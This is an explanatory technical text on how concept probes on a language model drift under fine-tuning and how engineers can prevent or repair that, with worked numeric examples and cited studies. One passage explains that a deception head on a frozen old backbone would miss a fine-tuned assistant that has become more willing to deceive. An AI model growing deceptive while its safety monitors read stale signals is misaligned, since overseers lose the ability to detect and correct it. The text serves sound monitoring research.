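*Score distillation* penalizes changes in a concept's score from its old value, with weight β. If the task pushes the score down with constant strength a, the score settles a/β below its old value. In the example of the customer's mobile number, the old score is 0.4. With a = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the score falls by 0.5 to −0.1, and the head misses the message. With β = 1, it falls only to 0.3. Score distillation resists an offset shift directly, while the concept loss resists it less because that loss hardly changes when the score of a clear case falls but stays on the right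 side of the threshold.

The distillation penalty applies to the fine-tuning data, where the drift formula predicts the largest changes. But if only 1% of the transcripts contain personal data, the penalty mostly keeps the scores of negatives fixed. It also preserves the old head's mistakes, so a head that wrongly flagged questions about card numbers will keep flagging them.

The penalty has to apply to the concept score itself. Under Learning without Forgetting, which distils only the network's final outputs, units in Filus and colleagues' frozen autoencoder still stopped activating. A frozen concept head could fail in the same way.

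*CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) distils concept scores directly. The model learns new image classes in groups and adds new concepts with them. An image-text model supplies the concept targets, so nobody has to label concepts by hand. The backbone is frozen, but the concept layer is retrained on each new group of classes without the old images. A distillation term keeps the old concepts' scores on the new images close to those from before retraining.

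Unlike the squared penalty, this term doesn't penalize a uniform shift in a concept's scores. It rescales each concept's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cubes them, and measures the cosine similarity between old and new, so adding 1 to every score doesn't change it. A concept's scores could all cross a fixed threshold without any penalty.

Distillation raised accuracy only slightly, by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points across six comparisons on two datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, average accuracy over all training phases was 68.2% without distillation and 68.8% with it when the classes arrived in ten groups. These figures measure class accuracy, so they don't show how much distillation helps the concepts. The classifier on top can adapt to modest changes in the concept scores, but the same changes can mislead a person who reads the scores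 or make a fixed threshold inaccurate.

Most of the model's accuracy came from a different technique, which imitates old classes using images of new ones. Javadi and colleagues store the average activation of every old class. For each one, they take images of the most similar new class and shift their activations by the difference between the two averages. Suppose the old class is sparrows, with an average of (2, 1), and the new class is finches, with an average of (3, 0). If a finch photograph has an activation of (3.4, 0.3), shifting it gives (2.4, 1.3), which stands in for a sparrow. Without these substitutes, accuracy in the ten-group test was about 26%.

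The substitutes work only while the backbone is frozen. If the backbone trained further, the stored sparrow average would still describe the old activations, so the engineers would face the same problem as with a frozen head.

### Holding activations or single directions in place

Engineers can instead penalise the distance between old and new activations. This protects every head that reads the layer, including heads that nobody has trained yet. It restricts fine-tuning more than score distillation does, because it penalises movement in every direction, whereas distilling one score penalises movement only along w.

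A stricter alternative removes the harmful part of each update. In the linear backbone, the task moves every activation along v, and the score changes because v overlaps with w. Subtracting the overlap gives

v′ = v − (w·v / w·w) w

For w = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.6), w·v is 0.6 and w·w is 5, so v′ = (0.6, 0.6) − 0.12 × (2, −1) = (0.36, 0.72), which is at right angles to w. If activations move only along v′, the concept score of every message stays the same, and there is no λ or β to choose. In this example, each step still changes the task output 90% as much as it would without the constraint.

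This works less well in a deep network, where a push at right angles to w can still change scores. To prevent that, the engineers would have to correct the weight updates themselves, using stored messages to calculate which updates affect the score. The correction would be exact only for the stored messages and for very small steps.

The number of heads also limits this method. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, protecting the bird model's 112 attributes still lets the activations change in at least 3,984 independent directions. With 4,096 heads whose directions are all independent, the activations can't change at all. A model with as many concepts as Steerling, which has 33,732, could protect only some of them this way.

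### Leaving the backbone fixed after the first task

Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old*, freeze the backbone after the first task. They first train their model, CONCIL, as an ordinary concept bottleneck on half of the classes and half of the concepts. Later phases add more classes and concepts but update only the concept layer and the classifier.

CONCIL fits the concept layer by linear regression with a penalty on large weights, so it can update the layer exactly without storing old images. With a single feature z, a concept label c and no penalty, the best weight is Σzc / Σz². If the old data gives 6/10 and the new data gives 2/10, the best weight for both together is (6 + 2) / (10 + 10) = 0.4. This calculation needs only the two sums from the old data. CONCIL does the same with matrices, for 25,000 features derived from the backbone's activations.

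Lai and colleagues call the result "absolute knowledge memory" because the concept layer is the same as if it had been trained on all the data at once. This holds only while f doesn't change, since the stored sums were computed from old activations. It also depends on what counts as a label, because when a new concept such as "curved beak" is added, the regression treats every earlier bird as having no curved beak.

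The classifier has a weaker guarantee. Its stored sums combine concept scores from each phase, but the concept layer changes between phases, so the sums mix scores from different versions of the layer. This is a small case of semantic drift within the method, since the earlier scores no longer mean quite what they did.

In the experiments, the concept scores were very stable. Lai and colleagues compared CONCIL with an ordinary bottleneck model that they trained further in every phase without any protection:

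| Concept accuracy | Phase 2 | Phase 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, CONCIL | 0.823 | 0.820 |
| Birds, no protection | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Animals, CONCIL | 0.971 | 0.970 |
| Animals, no protection | 0.926 | 0.749 |

A second measure, *forgetting*, is how far a model's accuracy on each phase's data has fallen from its earlier best. Averaged over the phases, the unprotected model lost 28 percentage points of concept accuracy on the animal data, while CONCIL lost less than half a point. On the bird data, neither model forgot concepts on average. The unprotected model's lower accuracy there seems to come mostly from learning later concepts badly rather than losing earlier ones, so the bird results in the table are weaker evidence about retention than they appear.

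With CONCIL, class forgetting was still 9 points on the birds and 10 on the animals. Predictions can change even when concept scores stay stable, because each new class gives the classifier another possible wrong answer.

A fixed backbone also limits what the model can learn later. Javadi and colleagues' results suggest how much the choice of backbone matters. With classes arriving in ten groups, their method averaged 65.3% accuracy on bird images with ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and 88.0% with a larger network trained on more images. On CIFAR-100, the same change of backbone raised accuracy from 68.8% to 85.6%. If a retailer's backbone already represents everything the new task needs, freezing it does little harm, but there is also little reason to fine-tune it.

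### Reading the concept from a copy of the old backbone

A team that needs both a trainable backbone and fixed scores can run the heads on a frozen copy of the old backbone while the new one trains freely and generates the replies. For "I've moved to 12 Elm Road", the copy still produces (1.2, 0.3) and the head still gives 1.6, whatever the deployed model does with the message. Every input keeps exactly the same score as long as the tokenisation, chat template and numerical precision don't change. Rakuten's detectors likewise run on a small separate model, which protects them from updates.

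The main drawback is the extra computation, but the copy only has to run up to the layer the head reads. If the head reads layer 12 of a 32-layer model, the retailer can discard the copy's other 20 layers. Running a message through the remaining 12 increases the computation needed to read it by about three eighths. Writing the reply takes no extra computation.

With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the team may not need to store a separate copy of the old backbone. LoRA leaves the original weights W unchanged, so setting its scaling factor α to zero in every layer restores the old backbone, and the same stored weights can serve both the heads and the assistant. The message has to go through the first layer with an adapter, and every layer after it, twice. This doesn't work if the engineers merge the adapter into W and don't keep the original.

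The frozen copy keeps the head's old weaknesses as well as its strengths. If customers start writing in a language the old backbone handled badly, fine-tuning may teach the assistant that language, but the head won't benefit.

More fundamentally, the score no longer describes the activations of the model that answers the customer. This doesn't matter for "personal data present", which is a fact about the message. The copy can still detect an address that needs redacting. But it matters a lot for a head meant to detect something about the model, such as whether it is about to refuse a request or is answering deceptively, because the copy can only indicate what the old model would have done. If fine-tuning made the assistant more willing to deceive, a deception head on the copy might give the same low score as before.

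Engineers also cannot use the copy to learn how the deployed assistant arrives at its reply. Removing the direction w from the copy's activations has no effect on the assistant, and removing it from the assistant's activations may no longer remove the concept. If the reply stage takes the copy's score as an input, a person can still change the reply by correcting that score, but the reply stage may come to rely on the side channel instead.

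## Repairing a head that has drifted

If engineers discover the drift only after an update, or lack the resources to run a second backbone, they have to repair the head. The table lists the repairs, starting with those that need the fewest resources.

| Repair | What it requires | What it can mend | What it can't mend |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Stored negatives | Offset shift | Misalignment, added meaning, loss, disuse |
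| Realignment | Unlabelled messages and the old backbone | Misalignment, sometimes added meaning | Loss, disuse, and often the threshold |
| Refitted head | New labels | Misalignment, offset shift, added meaning if the labels cover it | Loss, disuse |
| Retrained backbone | Many labels and a training run | All of these and loss | Disuse, unless the training also changes how the model uses the score |

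### Setting a new threshold

In the earlier offset shift example, every score fell by 0.6, so lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.6 restores all the old decisions. A new threshold doesn't help in the misalignment example, because the kettle complaint and the question about card numbers both score higher than the customer's mobile number. Any threshold low enough to catch the mobile number also flags the other two.

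The engineers can reset the threshold without knowing how far the scores moved. They run stored messages that contain no personal data through the new backbone and pick the threshold that flags the intended share, such as ten in 1,000. Shire and Kim tried this on seven pairs of models, two of them with a second dataset. In all nine cases, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%.

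The repair doesn't always restore recall. In the worst case, where the false-positive rate had risen from 1% to 15%, the head caught 35% of harmful prompts after the repair, compared with 40% before the update.

The stored messages must resemble current traffic. *The Base Case* (2026), an anonymous study that Shire and Kim summarise, found that a new threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the harmless prompts came from the same population as the original ones. The stored messages must also really be negatives, because a 1% threshold on 1,000 messages depends on the ten highest scores.

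Engineers without stored negatives can use unlabelled traffic to reset the threshold so that the head flags the same share of messages as before. If the concept becomes more common, this threshold will be too strict. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts in the traffic from 1% to 5%, the heads caught 21% to 23% of harmful prompts on one dataset, compared with 37% to 42% before the update.

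Another repair adjusts the activations. Many heads subtract the training average from each activation and divide by its standard deviation before computing the score. Engineers can recompute these statistics on the new backbone, but they need data with the same mix of positives and negatives as the training set. Suppose the positives average 2 along w and the negatives −2, so the average of a balanced training set is 0. In traffic with 1% positives, the average is −1.96, and subtracting it raises every score by 1.96. In Shire and Kim's results, false-positive rates after this repair were 1.0 to 1.7 times their target when the statistics came from balanced prompts, but about 5 to 24 times the target when they came from ordinary traffic.

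### Realigning the head without labels

A threshold can't correct the order of the scores, but a *realignment* can, by mapping the new activations back to the old ones:

1. Collect unlabelled messages, including some that resemble the fine-tuning data.
2. Run each message through both backbones and store f_old(x) and f_new(x) at the layer the head reads.
3. Find the matrix A that minimises the total squared distance, Σ |A f_new(x_i) − f_old(x_i)|².
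4. Apply the frozen head to A f_new(x).

The repaired score is

w·(A f_new(x)) + b = (Aᵀw)·f_new(x) + b

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Engineers can therefore compute Aᵀw once and use it as the head's new weights, with no extra work per message. If the average activation has moved too, they add a constant vector to the map, which only changes the offset b.

With 4,096 activations, each row of A has 4,096 unknowns, so infinitely many matrices fit 1,000 messages perfectly. To choose a matrix, engineers can penalize large entries (*ridge regression*) or allow only rotations and reflections (the *orthogonal Procrustes* solution).

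For a single head, the ridge map gives the same weights as training a new linear head, with the same penalty, to predict w·f_old(x), the old score without its offset. Realignment therefore copies the old head's predictions, including its mistakes. It also indirectly uses the old head's training labels, so it can do better than a refit when only a few new labels are available.

### A rotation in two dimensions

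Suppose messages with personal data have an average activation of (1, 0), other messages average (−1, 0), and the head has weights w = (1, 0) and bias b = 0. The average scores are then 1 and −1. Fine-tuning rotates all activations by 30 degrees, which moves the averages to (0.866, 0.5) and (−0.866, −0.5). The frozen head uses only the first coordinate, so the gap between the average scores shrinks to 86.6% of its original size.

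If the alignment messages vary in both directions, the fitted map is a rotation by 30 degrees the other way:

A = [0.866, 0.5; −0.5, 0.866]

The matrix A maps (0.866, 0.5) back to (0.75 + 0.25, −0.433 + 0.433) = (1, 0). The head's new weights, Aᵀw, are (0.866, 0.5), which again give an average score of 1.

| Change | New averages | Frozen head's scores | Scores after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
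| 30-degree rotation | ±(0.866, 0.5) | ±0.866 | ±1 |
| 90-degree rotation | ±(0, 1) | 0 | ±1 |
| Both kinds of message get the same activation | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

After a 90-degree rotation, the frozen head can't separate the averages at all, but the map still restores them completely. If both kinds of message now produce the same activation, no map can separate them, because a map sends equal activations to equal results.

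Real rotations can be larger than 30 degrees. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions at several stages of training two Olmo models. The cosine between the base model's direction and those of its later versions was 0.72 (about 44 degrees) for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (about 34 degrees) for the 32-billion-parameter one. The later versions' directions were within four degrees of each other, so a head trained on one of them may need little realignment on the next. But Tsatsos found that the angle alone isn't a reliable measure of how much accuracy a head has lost.

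### Duan's repair test

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, covering the same two models and four heads as the main benchmark but only three fine-tuning updates. For each combination of model, update and layer, Duan fitted one map on alignment prompts that did not appear in the test data and used it for all four heads. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70.

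Of the 216 cells, 105 needed no repair. Realignment succeeded in all of the other 111:

| Head | Cells needing repair, out of 54 | Original AUC | AUC after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 51 | 0.855 | 0.853–0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | 0.951 | 0.954–0.958 |
| High-stakes | 24 | – | – |
| Refusal-compliance | 9 | – | – |

Duan also tried random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs, in which the old and new activations came from different prompts. With either one, the heads performed much worse than with no repair. The repair therefore depended on fitting the map to old and new activations from the same prompt.

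The criterion is lenient. A head that falls from 0.85 to 0.71 and recovers to 0.78 passes, although it is still 0.07 below its original AUC, which is a big drop by the definition in Duan's benchmark. The 0.70 limit can be even easier to meet. In the main benchmark, 43% of LoRA cells had a big drop but only 14% fell below 0.70, so about two thirds of the heads with big drops were at or above the limit without any repair.

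The AUC figures are stronger evidence than the count of 111 successes, because the two most affected heads returned almost exactly to their original level. Duan reports these figures as the best label-free results, so they may be slightly too high. The test also can't show whether a few labels would have worked better, because Duan stopped at the least demanding repair that passed.

All three updates used small adapters, so the results may not extend to longer training. *Fighting the Drift* (2026), another anonymous study summarised by Shire and Kim, followed heads on two models through supervised, preference and reinforcement learning. Realignment often closed much of the gap between the unrepaired head and a refitted one, but it sometimes levelled off below the refitted head's performance or did worse than the unrepaired head.

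A map can also work for some concepts and fail for others. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from one small Pythia model to a larger one, which is harder than realigning two versions of the same model. The probes transferred reasonably well on most of eight datasets, but not on those for code and language. Retraining the failed probes on the same features restored their performance.

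### What realignment can miss

Realignment can preserve the ranking and still leave the threshold wrong. Duan doesn't name the fitting method, so Shire and Kim tried both ridge and Procrustes maps in 27 cases, nine of them from their own fine-tuning runs. The AUC stayed high, as it had without a repair. But the false-positive rate differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 with the Procrustes map.

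One possible reason is that the new activations rarely determine the old ones exactly, so a ridge map tends to produce scores with less spread. If the scores follow a bell curve and their spread falls by 10%, a threshold that used to flag 1% of harmless messages flags only about 0.5%. Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results. Whatever the cause, engineers should set a new threshold after realigning a head.

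Alignment can also fail to remove an added meaning if the alignment messages don't reveal it. Suppose the first activation number represents personal data, the second represents complaints, and the head has w = (1, 0) and b = 0. Before fine-tuning, a complaint without personal data has the activation (−0.2, 1) and scores −0.2. Fine-tuning adds the second number to the first, so the activation becomes (0.8, 1) and the score rises to 0.8.

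If the alignment messages include complaints, the fitted map subtracts the second number from the first and restores the complaint's score to −0.2. If they don't, the second number is zero in every alignment message, so a ridge map gives it no weight and the complaint's score stays at about 0.8.

The retailer therefore can't rely only on activations it stored before the update. It has to run the new support transcripts through the old backbone as well, so it must keep that backbone or be able to restore it. A single matrix can undo only changes that are close to linear. If the old backbone represented these transcripts badly, the map will reproduce the backbone's mistakes.

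### Refitting with new labels

A refitted head learns from labels instead of copying old scores, so it can correct an added meaning as long as the labelled messages include the kind that the old head wrongly flags.

Some updates make refitting easier. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained truth probes on base and later versions of two Olmo 3 models. Probes on the later versions had lower error than those on the base versions at every number of labels tested. A refit after broad training of this kind may need no more labels than the original head did, but narrow fine-tuning on support transcripts may not have the same benefit.

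If labels are scarce, engineers can start from the realigned weights and minimise

concept loss + (γ/2) |w_new − Aᵀw|²

where γ controls how strongly the new weights stay near the realigned ones. With few labels, the head changes little, and with more labels it can move further. This combines the old labels, which shaped w, with the new ones.

The new labels should come from the kind of messages the head will read. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a standard bound on the error of a concept head trained on one dataset and applied to another. The error on the second dataset is at most the error on the first, plus a term for the difference between their inputs, plus the combined error of the best single rule for both. The paper treats the last term as negligible by assuming that the concept has the same definition in both datasets. That assumption fails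 if the retailer's new labellers define personal data differently from the old ones.

A refitted head can make different decisions from the old one even if it has the same definition and accuracy. Two heads that are each correct on 92% of messages can disagree on up to 16% of them. If the retailer's staff check foreign phone numbers by hand because they know the old head misses them, those checks won't catch the mistakes of a new head with different weaknesses. The engineers should have someone read a sample of the messages the two heads disagree on.

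Refitting a head can also change the size of its scores, which affects any stage that uses them. The retailer's reply stage multiplies the personal-data score by 0.8 to set the level of caution. If a refitted head gives scores twice as large, their contribution to caution doubles, even though the ranking is the same. Engineers can rescale the new scores to match the old average and spread on stored messages, or refit the stage that uses them. If the definition has changed, the output should also get a new name or version number.

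### Retraining the backbone

If no refitted head works on any available layer, the engineers may have to retrain the backbone with the concept loss. This can restore lost information because the original message still contains it. But retraining also changes the activations that other heads read, so repairing "personal data present" could damage "angry customer". The engineers then need to retest every head on the backbone. If the old backbone is still available, running the head on a copy of it may take fewer resources.

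None of these repairs makes the model use a score it has learned to ignore. To fix that, engineers have to either retrain the part of the model that takes the score as input, for example on corrected concept values, or reduce how much the side channel can contribute.

### Adapting a concept bottleneck to new inputs

Researchers have also developed repairs for concept bottleneck models whose inputs have changed but whose backbone has not. These repairs, called *test-time adaptation*, adjust the model during use, without new labels. Changed inputs and a fine-tuned backbone both give the heads unfamiliar activations, but when only the inputs have changed, realigning the backbone to its earlier version would do nothing, because the two are identical.

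Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, describe what they believe is the first such method for bottlenecks on large pretrained backbones. Two simple classifiers on the same backbone guess each image's class, and the method keeps the more confident guess as a *pseudo-label*. It then adapts the model in three steps:

1. It adjusts the concept heads so that each class's scores resemble stored averages and covariances from the original data, with a penalty for moving far from the old weights.
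2. It retrains the classifier that reads the concept scores.
3. It adds a few new concept heads, with their own classifier, to capture information missing from the concept list.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with three ways of building the concepts. Average class accuracy rose in 12 of the 15 combinations and fell in three. The largest gain was on photographs of birds with unusual backgrounds, from 32.0% to 60.7%. In the three combinations where accuracy fell, the original bottleneck was more accurate than both classifiers that supplied the pseudo-labels. In the other 12, at least one of those classifiers was more accurate. The method therefore seems to help when the pseudo-labels come from a better classifier than the model it is repairing.

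The retailer should be careful with the same idea, because training the drifted head on its own flags would reinforce the added meaning. In the earlier example of refund requests, 69% of the messages that the head flagged contained no personal data.

The first step can also change what a concept score means. Suppose the original photographs show waterbirds on water, and the new ones show them on land. The "water" score should fall, but matching the old scores for waterbirds pushes it back up. In the experiments, this step had little effect when backgrounds changed, and most of the improvement came from the other two steps. After adaptation, land concepts began to count towards the prediction "waterbird". This change suited the new photographs, which show waterbirds on land, but class accuracy doesn't show whether the concept scores were still correct.

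He et al. (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, note that earlier research had not addressed how to adapt a model while keeping its concept predictions faithful. Their training-free method looks for concepts that respond too weakly or misleadingly on unfamiliar medical images, then uses a mask to amplify or mute them. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) instead changes the original model design so that concept representations stay within their usual range on unfamiliar images and human corrections still work.

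More recent work on ordinary image classifiers suggests that no single adaptation method is best. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compared adaptation methods for CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Adjusting the normalisation layers worked well for corrupted images but was less competitive for natural changes and fine distinctions between classes. Similarly, Choi and colleagues found that adapting the concept heads helped most with corrupted images, while adapting the classifier helped most with changed backgrounds.

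### Testing the repaired head

Engineers need to re-validate every repaired head at its new threshold, on messages they did not use to fit the map, choose the threshold or train the new weights. The test should include contrast pairs and messages from the new task, because a map or a refit can restore the average AUC without removing any meaning that drift has added to the head. If the score feeds into the model's output, they should also repeat the intervention test.

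After several updates, fitting each new map directly to the original backbone is safer than multiplying the maps from one version to the next. If three successive maps each preserved 95% of the separation between the classes, only about 86% would remain after the third. A direct map would avoid this accumulated loss, but the engineers would have to keep the original backbone as well as the latest one.
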